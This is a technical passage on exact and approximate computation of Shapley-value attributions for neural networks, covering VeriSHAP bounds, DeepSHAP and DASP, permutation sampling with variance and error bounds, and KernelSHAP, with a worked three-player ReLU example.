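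In *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, Marzouk and colleagues prove that interventional Shapley values take polynomial time to compute for every tensor train, if the feature distribution is also a tensor train. The computation suits parallel hardware because many processors can multiply neighbouring pairs of matrices at the same time, so a chain of 1,024 matrices takes only ten rounds. The polynomial-time result also covers decision trees, tree ensembles, linear models and linear recurrent networks, because they convert efficiently into tensor trains. The problem is #P-hard for general tensor networks, which can connect their arrays in any pattern instead of a chain.

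Neural networks can also be converted into tensor trains, but the matrices may become enormous. For binarized networks (all weights −1 or +1), Marzouk and colleagues show that the conversion takes time proportional to R^W multiplied by a polynomial in the depth and the number of features. W is the width (the number of neurons per layer), and each neuron is rewritten to switch on if at least R of its inputs, some of them negated, are true. The factor R^W is plausible because one can read the inputs one at a time while keeping a running count for each neuron, and W counts of up to about R have roughly R^W combinations.

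This is why bounding the width is enough for polynomial time, although the polynomial can still be too large to be useful. For a network with 64 inputs, 8 neurons per layer and R as high as 64, R^W is about 2.8 × 10^14. Limiting R to 4 reduces it to 65,536. Marzouk and colleagues treat R as a measure of sparsity and prove that when both R and the width are bounded, the values can be computed efficiently however deep the network is. Most networks used in practice have hundreds of neurons per layer and ordinary weights, so this result does not help with them.

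### Certified bounds for ordinary networks

*Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) presents VeriSHAP, an algorithm for networks that were not designed with Shapley values in mind. It computes a lower and an upper bound on each Shapley value and tightens them until they meet or the user stops it. The true value is guaranteed to lie between the bounds at every stage.

The algorithm borrows bound propagation from neural network verification, which tries to prove statements such as "no small change to this image will change its label". Given a range for each input, bound propagation computes a range for each neuron, layer by layer, up to the output. For instance, if b and c both lie between 0 and 1, then b − c lies between −1 and 1, and max(0, b − c) lies between 0 and 1. More precise versions also track linear functions of the inputs.

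VeriSHAP sorts the coalitions into branches. Each branch includes some players, excludes others and leaves the rest undecided. An undecided player's mask can be any number from 0 (masked) to 1 (kept), which blends the player's reference value with its true value. Bounds that hold for all these blends also hold for the real coalitions.

Take player a in the ReLU example, and let b and c now stand for masks. The marginal contribution of a is

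max(0, 2 + b − c) − max(0, b − c).

If c is excluded, this is (2 + b) − b, which is exactly 2 whether or not b is present. If c is included, it is (1 + b) − 0, which lies between 1 and 2. These are the tightest possible bounds. Plain ranges would give 1 to 3 when c is excluded, because they don't account for the same b appearing in both terms.

Next, the algorithm weights each branch by the total Shapley weight of its coalitions. This weight equals the probability that, in a random order of the players, all the branch's included players come before a and all its excluded players come after a. For a branch with s decided players, r of them included, the weight is r!(s − r)!/(s + 1)!, however many players are undecided. With only c decided, each branch has weight 1/2. The Shapley value of a therefore lies between 1/2 × 2 + 1/2 × 1 = 1.5 and 1/2 × 2 + 1/2 × 2 = 2.

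The branch without c needs no more splitting. Splitting the other branch on b gives the coalitions {c}, with marginal contribution 1 and weight 1/6, and {b, c}, with marginal contribution 2 and weight 1/3. The lower and upper bounds are now both 1 + 1/6 + 2/3 = 11/6.

Here VeriSHAP saved only one split, but with 60 players, a branch that closes after two decisions can account for 2^57 coalitions at once. Boetius and colleagues say that the algorithm can stop once the marginal contribution is linear in every branch. The example suggests that it has to be constant, since 1 + b is linear and that branch still needed splitting.

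VeriSHAP splits thousands of branches at a time on a graphics processor (GPU), starting with those that add most to the gap between the bounds. It bounds v(S) instead of the marginal contributions, so all players can share one set of branches. A branch then needs no further splitting once v is constant across it.

### How far the bounds reach

Boetius and colleagues tested a small convolutional network trained on MNIST. They divided an image of a 2 into an 8 by 8 grid of superpixels, used a baseline of zero, and computed all 64 exact Shapley values for the "4" score in 34 seconds on one GPU. The bounds on these values already showed the main pattern after 25 seconds.

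That case was easy because the value function was constant across many coalitions, and bound propagation detected this. The value function was constant probably largely because MNIST digits sit on a black background. If black is stored as zero, masking an all-black superpixel changes nothing, so the superpixel is a dummy. The run took 512 rounds of at most 4,096 splits each, or at most about 2.1 million splits, roughly enough to enumerate the coalitions of 21 players. The problem may therefore have been closer in size to 21 players than to 64. Boetius and colleagues ran the algorithm for up to 15 minutes on the same MNIST network with the average image as the baseline, and on networks trained on photographs of clothing. They allowed up to two hours for colour photographs and traffic signs.

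They also tested networks on tabular data, with 100 background samples and ten inputs per dataset. The table gives median times in seconds. "Within 10%" means that every Shapley value is known to within ±10% of the output being explained. A dash means the method ran out of GPU memory or took more than ten minutes.

| Dataset | Players d | Enumeration | VeriSHAP, within 10% | VeriSHAP, within 1% | VeriSHAP, exact |
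|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obesity | 16 | 4 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| German | 20 | 9 | 16 | 19 | 20 |
| Mushroom | 22 | – | 17 | 20 | 25 |
| Default | 23 | – | 127 | 132 | 133 |
| Auto | 25 | – | 81 | 213 | 316 |
| Steel | 27 | – | 37 | 322 | – |
| BreastCancer | 30 | – | 49 | 322 | – |
| Annealing | 38 | – | 269 | – | – |
| Sonar | 60 | – | 13 | – | – |

The SHAP library's exact method, which enumerates coalitions, was faster than VeriSHAP up to 2^20 coalitions but ran out of memory beyond that. VeriSHAP found exact values for up to 2^25 coalitions and bounds within 10 per cent for 2^60. It failed to reach useful bounds on three other datasets, HepatitisC (28 features), LungCancer (56 features) and Online News (58 features).

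VeriSHAP's exact results are less impressive than the dashes suggest, because enumeration ran out of memory due to a software limit that evaluating the coalitions in batches would avoid. The Mushroom network has a single hidden layer of eight units, like the German one, so enumerating its 2^22 coalitions at the same speed would take about 25 to 35 seconds, against 25 for VeriSHAP. VeriSHAP's advantage is much clearer for larger games. With 30 players, enumeration at that speed would take well over an hour, while VeriSHAP's bounds came within 10 per cent in 49 seconds.

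With 60 players, the average Shapley value is one sixtieth of the total, or about 1.7 per cent of the output if v(no players) is close to zero. Bounds of plus or minus 10 per cent are too wide to establish even the sign of a value that small. On the first Sonar input, after 400 seconds, the bounds had narrowed to plus or minus 1.1 per cent, still about two thirds of the average value.

The tabular networks were also tiny, with at most three hidden layers of 64 units. But size alone may not be the main problem. When Boetius and colleagues trained Mushroom networks with between 1 and 32,768 hidden units, the running time grew only in proportion to the number of parameters. They suggest that the larger networks had learned much the same decision boundary as the smaller ones. Smooth activation functions can be harder to handle. Replacing ReLUs with tanh units increased the time for the exact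 computation on Mushroom from 25 to 670 seconds. The width of the first bounds strongly predicts how many branches the algorithm will need (a correlation of 0.956 on logarithmic scales), so a user can tell early whether a network will be difficult.

### Passing attributions back through the layers

DeepSHAP takes about as long as a forward and a backward pass for each background sample. Lundberg and Lee based it on a connection between Shapley values and DeepLIFT, an earlier attribution method that compares every unit's activation on the input with its activation on a reference. The Shapley values of a network's individual parts are often easy to compute. A linear layer's values come directly from its weights, the input to a single-input activation function receives the full attribution, and the values for a maximum of M inputs take only on the order of M² steps to compute. DeepSHAP combines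 these values by a chain rule, working backwards from the output.

DeepLIFT has two rules for passing credit back through a unit. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) describes the simpler one, Rescale, which divides a unit's credit among its inputs in proportion to how much each changed the weighted sum. In the ReLU example, a, b and c change the sum by 2, 1 and −1, so Rescale gives them those credits. These add up to the correct total of 2, but they are the Shapley values of the unit without its ReLU. Rescale uses only the unit's values at the input and the reference, so it doesn't account for the ReLU's effect on the value of {c}.

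The other rule, RevealCancel, separates the inputs that push the sum up from those that push it down. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) shows that the rule is equivalent to treating the two groups as players, computing their exact Shapley values, and dividing each group's value proportionally among its members. In the example, a and b together get 5/2 and c gets −1/2, so a gets 5/3 and b gets 5/6. Using more groups could improve the approximation, but the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of groups.

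DeepSHAP assumes that correct attributions for the parts of a network combine into correct attributions for the whole. Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019) point out in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values Approximation* that the chain rule does not generally hold for Shapley values. In the ReLU example, Rescale is exact for both the linear sum and the ReLU, but their combination is still wrong. Running DeepSHAP again does not reduce the error, because it gives the same answer. More background samples represent the data better, but each sample introduces its own bias, and these biases are not guaranteed to cancel.

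Ancona and colleagues proposed Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation (DASP) as a more accurate alternative. For a given player and coalition size, DASP estimates the network's average output over all coalitions of that size, with and without the player. The difference between the two averages is the player's average marginal contribution at that size, and the mean of these differences over all sizes is the estimated Shapley value.

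DASP estimates each average without sampling coalitions. If k players are chosen at random, simple formulas give the mean and variance of the weighted sum entering each first-layer unit. DASP assumes this sum is normally distributed, calculates the mean and variance after the activation function, and repeats this layer by layer. It also treats the units in a layer as independent, although they all depend on the same coalition.

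For player a at k = 1, the sum from the other players is 1 if b is present and −1 if c is present. DASP replaces these two possibilities with a normal distribution of mean 0 and variance 1. This changes the average output of the ReLU without a from 0.50 to 0.40, and the marginal contribution of a from 1.50 to 1.61. The normal distribution causes no error at k = 0 or k = 2, where only one coalition is possible. The table compares the methods on all three players, using the exact mean and variance for DASP.

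| Method | a | b | c | Squared error, summed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1.833 | 0.833 | −0.667 | 0 |
| Rescale | 2.000 | 1.000 | −1.000 | 0.167 |
| RevealCancel | 1.667 | 0.833 | −0.500 | 0.056 |
| DASP | 1.870 | 0.915 | −0.653 | 0.008 |

DASP is the most accurate of the three here, but its values add up to 2.13 instead of 2, so it does not satisfy efficiency. An example with one small unit tests only the normal approximation, because it has no later layers where the independence assumption could introduce errors.

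The full DASP method needs on the order of d² network evaluations, and each takes about twice as much computation as usual because it computes a variance along with every mean. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, that is equivalent to about 1.2 million ordinary passes. Using only ten coalition sizes reduces this to about 16,000. Adding sizes uses more computation, but even with all of them, the errors from the normal approximation and the independence assumption remain. Ancona and colleagues acknowledge that the method may never reach the exact values.

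In the 2019 paper that introduced DASP, it was more accurate than DeepLIFT on medical records, DNA sequences and MNIST digits, and the sampling methods of the time needed many more evaluations to match it. Sampling methods have since improved, so the comparison with them is out of date. DeepSHAP's published errors are hard to generalize to other networks. Chen, Lou and colleagues measured root mean squared errors of 0.70 to 1.31 for it on three tabular datasets, but they were explaining HarsanyiNets, and the DeepLIFT rules that DeepSHAP uses were not designed for the "and" step in those networks. According to the survey by Chen, Covert and colleagues, DeepSHAP still supported more types of layer than DASP and ShapNets in 2022.

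## Sampling feature orders: the Monte Carlo estimator and its guarantees

Averaging over random orders of the features needs only forward passes, so it works for any network. Its error shrinks towards zero as the number of sampled orders grows, unlike that of DeepSHAP or DASP. Mann and Shapley used random sampling in 1960 to study voting power in the US electoral college. Castro, Gómez and Tejada analysed the method for games in general in *Polynomial calculation of the Shapley value based on sampling* (2009). Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied it to classifiers in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (2010) and returned to it in 2014.

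### One random order at a time

The estimator draws n orders at random, with all d! orders equally likely. In each order, it unmasks the players one at a time and records the change in output as each player is unmasked. It then averages each player's n changes. A player's expected change in a single random order is its exact Shapley value, so the average is an unbiased estimate for any n.

The estimator also satisfies efficiency in every run, not just on average. The changes along one order add up to v(all players) − v(no players), because every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign.

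The same cancellation works within each group of players when the groups don't interact with one another. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, prove that if a game is a sum of separate games on separate groups, the estimates from any single order sum to the correct total for each group. In one of their examples, the exact values of three interacting players are −1.11, 0.60 and 0.78, and averaging an order with its reverse gave −1.55, 1.48 and 0.34. The individual estimates are poor, but both sets of values sum to 0.27.

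One order takes d + 1 evaluations. Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues (2022), in *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation*, point out that this is about half as many as computing each marginal contribution separately, because the evaluation after adding one feature is also the evaluation before adding the next. The first and last evaluations are the same for every order and can be reused, so each order takes about d evaluations.

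Different orders can also pass through the same coalition. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) recommends storing each coalition's value to avoid computing it twice. The saving depends on d. With 14 players, 1,000 random orders visit about 6,300 different coalitions in some 13,000 steps, so storage roughly halves the work. With 196 players and 25 orders, it saves about three evaluations out of 4,900.

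### Sampling the background at the same time

For interventional values with B background samples, each order takes about d × B forward passes. Drawing one background row at random for each order and using it throughout reduces this to about d passes. The estimate remains unbiased because the interventional Shapley value is the average of the baseline Shapley values over the background rows.

Using one random row per order adds noise. Let σ² be the variance of a player's marginal contribution between orders when v uses all B rows, and let τ² be the variance between rows for a fixed order, averaged over orders. Averaging over n orders with all B rows gives an estimate with variance σ²/n. With the same number of passes, we can run nB orders with one random row each, which gives a variance of (σ² + τ²)/(nB). Drawing single rows therefore gives a lower variance when τ² < (B − 1)σ².

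Suppose the ReLU example has 200 background rows, half of them (0, 0, 0) and half (1, 1, 1). For player a, one order with all the rows has a variance of 0.035, while 200 orders with one row each have a variance of 0.0045. If the background has only one row of each kind, one order with both rows has the lower variance, still 0.035, compared with 0.455 for two orders with one random row each.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko's algorithm draws a new order and a new row for every player. Each marginal contribution takes two passes, which aren't shared between players. Using the same row before and after unmasking the player cancels much of the noise, but the estimates satisfy efficiency only on average. If all players instead share each order and its row, the estimates sum to f(x) minus the average output over the rows drawn, which is close to the correct total but not exact.

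### How many orders are enough

The n sampled orders are independent, so the variance of player i's estimate is σᵢ²/n, where σᵢ² is the variance of the player's marginal contribution over random orders. The standard error (the typical size of the error) is σᵢ/√n, so halving it takes four times as many orders.

To calculate n in advance, we need to know something about the marginal contributions. The 2009 analysis assumed a known variance and used the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent samples is approximately normal. Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2013), in *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation*, object that this holds only in the limit, and that nobody can tell how far off it is for a finite n without knowing the distribution. They give two bounds that hold for every n. For an error of at most ε with probability at least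 1 − δ, it is enough to have

n ≥ σ² / (δε²) if the variance σ² is known (Chebyshev's inequality), or

n ≥ r² ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) if only the range r is known (Hoeffding's inequality).

If the network's output lies between 0 and 1, each marginal contribution lies between −1 and 1, so r = 2. The table shows how many orders it takes to estimate one player's value with an error of 0.01, given 196 players and a single baseline. In the rows that use a standard deviation, its assumed value is 0.05.

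| What we know | Method | Confidence | Orders | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range of 2 | Hoeffding | at least 95% | 73,778 | 14.5 million |
| Standard deviation of 0.05 | Chebyshev | at least 95% | 500 | 98,000 |
| Standard deviation of 0.05 | normal approximation | about 95% | 97 | 19,000 |
| Standard deviation of 0.05 | one standard error | about 68% | 25 | 4,900 |

The first and last rows differ by a factor of about 2,950, mostly because Hoeffding's inequality must hold for the worst possible game. One such game is parity, where the output is 1 when an odd number of players is present and 0 otherwise. Every marginal contribution is then 1 or −1, and with 196 players its standard deviation is 1, which is 20 times the 0.05 in the table and accounts for a factor of 20², or 400. Requiring 95 per cent confidence instead of one standard error adds a factor of 3.8, and the remaining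 factor of 1.9 arises because Hoeffding's inequality is looser than a bound based on the normal distribution.

A standard deviation around 0.05 is realistic for many networks. If adding a player never lowers the output, the changes along an order are nonnegative and sum to at most 1, so the players' variances also sum to at most 1. With 196 players, the average variance is then at most 1/196, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.07. This isn't a strict limit for real networks, because adding a patch sometimes lowers their output, but they are unlikely to resemble the parity game.

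A standard error of 0.01 is still too large to tell whether a typical patch's value is positive or negative, since 196 values that sum to at most 1 average at most 0.005. Reducing the standard error to 0.001 takes 2,500 orders, or 490,000 evaluations.

In practice, people estimate the standard deviation from the same orders they use for the Shapley values, and this estimate can be far too low when a player has a large effect in only a few coalitions. Consider a player that raises the output from 0 to 1 in 3 per cent of orders and has no effect in the rest. Its Shapley value is 0.03. There is a 47 per cent chance that 25 random orders include none of those in which it has an effect, and then the estimated value and standard error are both 0. Hoeffding's inequality avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on an estimated variance.

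The table also applies to only one player at a time. To cover all players at once, the usual approach divides the permitted failure probability δ among the d players. *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (2019) does this for permutation sampling. Hoeffding's bound then has ln(2d/δ) in place of ln(2/δ), which raises the requirement for 196 players from 73,778 to about 179,000 orders. The increase is only a factor of 2.4 because every order provides a sample for every player.

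### Reversed pairs

Every order has a reverse, in which the players before player i come after it. Using both is a form of antithetic sampling, which replaces independent samples with pairs whose errors tend to cancel. If γ is the covariance between a player's changes in an order and in its reverse, the average of the two has variance (σ² + γ)/2, compared with σ²/2 for two independent orders. *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* (2026) concludes that pairing reduces the variance for a given player exactly when its γ is negative.

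The six orders of the ReLU example form three reversed pairs. Each entry below is a player's change averaged over the two orders in a pair.

| Pair of orders | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c and c, b, a | 2 | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| a, c, b and b, c, a | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| b, a, c and c, a, b | 3/2 | 1 | −1/2 |
| Variance of a random pair | 1/18 | 1/18 | 1/18 |
| Variance of two independent orders | 5/72 | 5/72 | 1/9 |

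Pairing halves the variance for c and reduces it by a fifth for a and b. The mean squared error, summed over the players, falls from 1/4 to 1/6. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that one order paired with its reverse gives exact values if no interaction involves more than two players, so the remaining error comes entirely from the three-way interaction.

Pairing each order with its reverse increases the variance in the parity game with three players. A player's change is 1 if it enters first or last and −1 if it enters second. Reversing the order swaps first and last and leaves second in place, so the player's change is the same in both orders. The variance of the average is 8/9 for a reversed pair and 4/9 for two independent orders. With an even number of players, the two changes always have opposite signs, so a single pair gives the exact value of 0.

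Such symmetric games are rare in practice. Reversed pairs were the most accurate of the established sampling methods when Mitchell and colleagues tested them on boosted decision trees. A reversed order also takes no more evaluations than any other order.

### Stratifying by coalition size

Every coalition size has the same total weight in the Shapley formula, so a player's value is the plain average of d means, one for each size. Stratified sampling estimates these means separately. The variance σ² is the average variance within a size plus the variance between the means of different sizes. Taking the same number of samples from every size removes the second term.

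In the ReLU example, player c's marginal contribution is 0 to the empty coalition and −1 to every other coalition. It depends only on the coalition's size, so averaging one sample from each size gives the exact Shapley value, −2/3. Player a's marginal contributions to {b} and {c} are 2 and 1, so the same method has a variance of 1/36, compared with 5/108 for averaging three random orders.

Samples are most useful in the sizes where the marginal contribution varies most. *Variance reduced Shapley value estimation for trustworthy data valuation* (2022) proves that with the best allocation, the estimate's variance is never larger than with random orders. The best allocation depends on the variance within each size, which is unknown at the start. Maleki and colleagues allocate samples in proportion to the two-thirds power of the size (counting player i), because the range of the marginal contribution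 can grow with size in the games they consider. That reason doesn't apply to a network whose output always lies between 0 and 1, because the range is then at most 2 at every size.

Castro, Gómez and colleagues (2017), in *Improving polynomial estimation of the Shapley value by stratified random sampling*, estimated the variances and reported gains of around 30 per cent on average and over 80 per cent in the best cases. Whether a 30 per cent gain is worthwhile depends on how the algorithm uses its evaluations. A separate sample for one player and one coalition size takes two evaluations to give one marginal contribution, while an order gives d marginal contributions for about d evaluations, because consecutive contributions share an evaluation. If stratification gives up this sharing, it has to halve the variance to break even.

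There are also d sizes for each of d players, and the version Mitchell and colleagues tested needs at least 2d² samples. For 196 players that is 76,832, so the method cannot run on a budget of 4,900 evaluations. It also helps little when a player's effect depends on which other players are present rather than on how many.

### Sampling through the multilinear extension

Guillermo Owen showed in 1972 that the Shapley value is also an integral:

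φᵢ = ∫₀¹ eᵢ(q) dq, where eᵢ(q) = E[v(E ∪ {i}) − v(E)]

Here E is a random coalition that includes each of the other players independently with probability q. A particular coalition of size s has probability q^s (1 − q)^(d−1−s). Integrating this over q gives s!(d − 1 − s)!/d!, which is the weight in the Shapley formula. In the ReLU example, player a contributes 2 unless c is present and b is absent, in which case it contributes 1. So e(q) = 2 − q(1 − q), and the integral is 2 − 1/6 = 11/6.

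Okhrati and Lipani (2020), in *A Multilinear Sampling Algorithm to Estimate Shapley Values*, estimate the integral by setting q to 0, 1/Q, 2/Q and so on up to 1, drawing M random coalitions at each value, and averaging the marginal contributions. Their "halved" version draws coalitions only for q up to 1/2 and also uses each coalition's complement as a draw at 1 − q. On a credit-scoring network with 15 features, the halved version had less than a quarter of the mean squared error of sampling random orders.

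If we drew q at random instead of from a grid, every coalition size would be equally likely and the variance for each player would be the same as with random orders. The improvement must therefore come from spacing q evenly and, in the halved version, from the complements. Even spacing is a looser form of stratifying by size, because coalition size still varies for a given q. With 196 players and q = 1/2, its standard deviation is about 7.

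Pollmann and Staudacher (2026) point out in *On Importance Sampling and Multilinear Extensions for Approximating Shapley Values* that the grid also introduces bias. As printed, Okhrati and Lipani's algorithm sums over Q + 1 grid points but divides by Q. For player a and Q = 10, it averages 2.035 instead of 1.833, however many coalitions it draws at each point. Mitchell and colleagues use the trapezoid rule, which gives the two endpoints half weight and brings the average to 1.835. Okhrati and Lipani prove convergence to the exact values only as both Q and M grow, but in their experiments they fixed M at 2 and increased only Q.

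Even the trapezoid rule can be far off if e(q) changes sharply near 0 or 1. Suppose one of 196 patches raises the output by 1 when it is the only one visible and has no effect otherwise. Its Shapley value is 1/196, or about 0.005, but the trapezoid rule with ten intervals gives 0.05 because the endpoint q = 0 has a weight of 1/20. Pollmann and Staudacher propose unbiased alternatives that combine the multilinear extension with stratified and importance sampling (drawing some coalitions more often and giving them less weight to compensate). None of the grid versions satisfies efficiency in every run, because the marginal contributions no longer follow a path from the empty coalition to the full one.

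### Spreading the orders out

Random orders sometimes resemble one another, and similar orders give partly redundant information. Mitchell and colleagues developed several ways of choosing orders that differ more from one another. Quasi-Monte Carlo methods use the same idea, replacing random points with evenly spread ones.

Kernel herding selects orders one by one. It measures the similarity of two orders as exp(−4u), where u is the fraction of player pairs that the two orders rank differently. The similarity is 1 for identical orders and 0.018 for an order and its reverse. At each step, the algorithm draws 25 random candidates and keeps the one least similar to the orders already chosen. Under certain conditions, the error falls in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n.

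The benefit of herding fades as the number of players grows. Mitchell and colleagues calculate a discrepancy score for how unevenly a set of orders covers all possible ones. The score multiplied by a measure of how irregular the game is gives an upper bound on the error. For 1,000 orders of 10 players, the score is 0.013 with herding and 0.027 with reversed pairs. For 200 players, the scores are 0.026 and 0.027. A likely reason is that long random orders all differ from each other by about the same amount. Two random orders disagree on the ranking of 50 per cent of pairs on average, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points for 10 players but only 2.4 for 200, so with 200 players the best of 25 candidate orders is barely better than the rest.

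Herding also has to compare each candidate with all the earlier choices. Choosing 1,000 orders of 200 players took 242 seconds, while the network evaluations would take 200 seconds at 1,000 passes a second. A related method, sequential Bayesian quadrature, also gives the orders unequal weights, but its running time grows with the cube of n.

The orthogonal design is much faster. It treats orders as points on a sphere in d − 1 dimensions, with each order opposite its reverse. It picks d − 1 random directions at right angles to one another, adds their opposites, and converts each direction to the nearest order. Each position in the batch is still equally likely to hold any order, so the estimate is unbiased.

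With three players, the sphere is a circle and the six orders are spaced evenly around it. Two directions at right angles always fall in different reversed pairs, so each batch consists of two of the three pairs in the table above. The variance of the estimate for c is 1/72, compared with 1/36 for two independently chosen pairs and 1/18 for four independent orders.

A full batch contains 2(d − 1) orders, which for 196 players means 390 orders and about 76,000 evaluations. A budget of 4,900 evaluations would cover only a small part of the batch. In Mitchell and colleagues' experiments on tabular data, the orthogonal design performed about as well as reversed pairs when there were few orders, and better when there were more. Like reversed pairs, it reduces the variance only if the changes in different orders are negatively correlated on balance, and no theorem guarantees this for every network.

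Their last design places points on the sphere with a Sobol sequence, a standard quasi-Monte Carlo method for filling a cube evenly. The convergence rates for the cube do not apply to feature orders. Reversed pairs were more accurate than this design on four of the six tabular datasets with boosted trees. The choice of design made less difference for some of the small neural networks they tested. They suggest that those networks may have fewer high-order interactions, which would leave less variance for any design to remove.

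## KernelSHAP: estimating all values at once by regression

When we sample random orders, the value of each coalition enters the estimates of only two players, the one just unmasked and the one that comes next. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, instead fits a single linear function to all the evaluated coalitions, so every value affects every player's estimate. This works because the Shapley values are the coefficients of a weighted linear regression, as Charnes and colleagues showed in 1988.

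### The regression identity

The regression gives each player i a number φᵢ and predicts the value of a coalition by adding its members' numbers to v(none). Few games fit this pattern exactly, so we look for the numbers with the smallest weighted squared error:

minimise Σ k(S) [ v(none) + Σ_{i in S} φᵢ − v(S) ]²

subject to φ₁ + … + φ_d = v(all) − v(none).

The outer sum covers every coalition except the empty one and the full one, which the constraint takes care of. With s players in S, and C(d, s) for the number of coalitions of size s, the weight is

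k(S) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, s) · s · (d − s) ].

This weight is the "kernel" in KernelSHAP. With these weights, the best-fitting numbers are exactly the Shapley values. We can check this by solving the regression, which gives φᵢ as a sum of coalition values with the same coefficients as the Shapley formula. The value of a coalition that contains player i has the coefficient 1/[C(d, s) · s], which equals (s − 1)!(d − s)!/d!. The value of a coalition without player i has the coefficient −1/[C(d, s) · (d − s)], which equals −s!(d − s − 1)!/d!.

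The kernel is largest for very small and very large coalitions, mainly because it divides by C(d, s), the number of coalitions of size s, which is small at either end and enormous in the middle. For 196 players, each single-player coalition has a weight of 0.005, and each coalition of size 98 has a weight of about 3.5 × 10⁻⁶⁰. The factor s(d − s) also makes the total weight of all coalitions of size 1 49 times that of all coalitions of size 98. Very small and very large coalitions are also the easiest to interpret. If only one player is kept, the prediction contains only that player's number, and if only one is masked, the constraint leaves only the masked player's number unknown. The value of a coalition of 98 players constrains only the sum of 98 numbers.

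In the ReLU example, d is 3 and all six weights are 1/3, so the fit is an ordinary least-squares problem. The three φ values must sum to 2, so the prediction for {b, c} is 2 − φ_a. This matches v(bc) = 0 when φ_a = 2, which also matches v(a) = 2. Likewise, φ_b = 1 matches both {b} and {a, c}. For c, matching {c} requires φ_c = 0 and matching {a, b} requires φ_c = −1, with an average of −1/2. The averages 2, 1 and −1/2 sum to 2.5, which is 0.5 too much, so the best fit subtracts 1/6 from each. This gives 11/6, 5/6 and −2/3, the exact Shapley values.

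Suppose we evaluate only {a}, {b, c}, {b} and {a, c}. They determine φ_a = 2 and φ_b = 1, and the constraint gives φ_c = −1. Masking one feature at a time gave the same values, which have a squared error of 1/6. The fit matches all four coalition values exactly because the sample omits {c}, the only coalition that the ReLU affects. A close fit to the sampled coalitions is therefore no evidence that the estimates are accurate.

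### The sampled estimator and its unbiased version

KernelSHAP draws m coalitions at random, with probabilities proportional to their kernel weights, and fits the regression to only those coalitions. Every draw has the same weight in the fit because the sampling already accounts for the kernel.

Covert and Lee write the solution in matrix form. Let z be a coalition written as a column of d ones and zeros, with a one for each player it keeps, and let **1** be the column of all ones. With E for the average over the kernel's probabilities, define

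A = E[z zᵀ] and b = E[z (v(z) − v(none))].

The Shapley values are then

φ = A⁻¹ (b − c**1**), where c = [ **1**ᵀA⁻¹b − v(all) + v(none) ] / (**1**ᵀA⁻¹**1**).

The number c makes the values sum to the right total. KernelSHAP replaces both A and b with averages over the sampled coalitions z₁ to z_m:

Â = (1/m) Σ zⱼzⱼᵀ and b̂ = (1/m) Σ zⱼ (v(zⱼ) − v(none)).

But A doesn't depend on the network at all. Its entries are the probabilities that a random coalition includes a given player, or a given pair of players, and we can calculate them without a single forward pass. Every diagonal entry is 1/2. The other entries are all equal, at 1/6 for three players and about 0.415 for 196. Covert and Lee's unbiased KernelSHAP uses this exact A and estimates only b, by

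b̄ = (1/m) Σ zⱼ v(zⱼ) − E[z] v(none).

The estimate is now a linear function of b̄, whose expected value is b, so it is unbiased for any number of samples m. Because b̄ is an average of m independent terms, the estimate's variance is exactly 1/m times the variance from a single draw.

Neither argument works for the original KernelSHAP. As m grows, Â approaches A and b̂ approaches b, so the estimate approaches the exact values and is consistent. At a fixed m, however, Â and b̂ come from the same sample, and the average of Â⁻¹b̂ over many runs need not equal A⁻¹b, even though Â and b̂ are each right on average. Covert and Lee left open whether the estimator is biased. Mayer and Wüthrich answer that it cannot be called unbiased, because at every m there is some chance that the sampled regression has no unique solution. In the ReLU example, four random draws all come from the same complementary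 pair, such as {a} and {b, c}, with probability 1/27. The fit then determines φ_a and the sum φ_b + φ_c, but not φ_b and φ_c separately.

Mayer and Wüthrich also prove Covert and Lee's conjecture that the original estimator's errors become normally distributed with a variance proportional to 1/m, and they give a formula for that variance.

### Why the unbiased version is noisier

On the earlier sample {a}, {b, c}, {b}, {a, c}, KernelSHAP returned 2, 1 and −1. Unbiased KernelSHAP returns 5/3, 1/6 and 1/6 on the same sample, with a squared error of 7/6, seven times that of KernelSHAP.

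The gap grows with larger samples. By Mayer and Wüthrich's formula, KernelSHAP's mean squared error in this game is about 0.67/m for large m. The error of unbiased KernelSHAP is 11.8/m, almost 18 times as large. (Random orders have an error of 1/m, since each takes two new evaluations.)

The regression has an advantage because its error depends only on the residuals, the differences between the coalition values and the best linear fit. If the game were the sum 2a + b − c, KernelSHAP would return the exact values from any sample that gives a unique solution. Unbiased KernelSHAP would still return 5/3, 1/6 and 1/6 from the four coalitions above, because their values are the same in both games. It multiplies whole coalition values by random vectors and relies on averaging to cancel the noise, including noise from the part of the game that a linear function fits exactly. Covert and Lee recommend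 the original KernelSHAP for this reason, and they found in experiments that its bias is negligible.

Covert and Lee also extend both estimators to games whose values include a random component, drawing that component again for every sampled coalition. For interventional values, we could then draw one background row per coalition. The estimates remain consistent, but the random choice of rows adds noise to the residuals, without the cancellation that comes from using one row throughout a random order.

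### Where bias comes from in practice

The bias from inverting a sampled matrix is usually a minor problem. In estimators of this type, the bias typically shrinks in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of samples. The squared bias therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/m², faster than the variance, and soon becomes a small part of the error.

Penalties can do more damage. According to Covert and Lee, the KernelSHAP code in the SHAP library allows an L1 penalty, which adds a multiple of |φ₁| + … + |φ_d| to the quantity that the fit minimises. This shortens the explanation by setting small values to exactly zero. Suppose we evaluate all six coalitions of the ReLU example, so that there is no sampling error, and add twice the sum of absolute values to the sum of squared errors. The fit then returns 3/2, 1/2 and 0. The explanation omits feature c, whose exact value is −2/3, and more sampling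 can't correct this because we have already evaluated every coalition.

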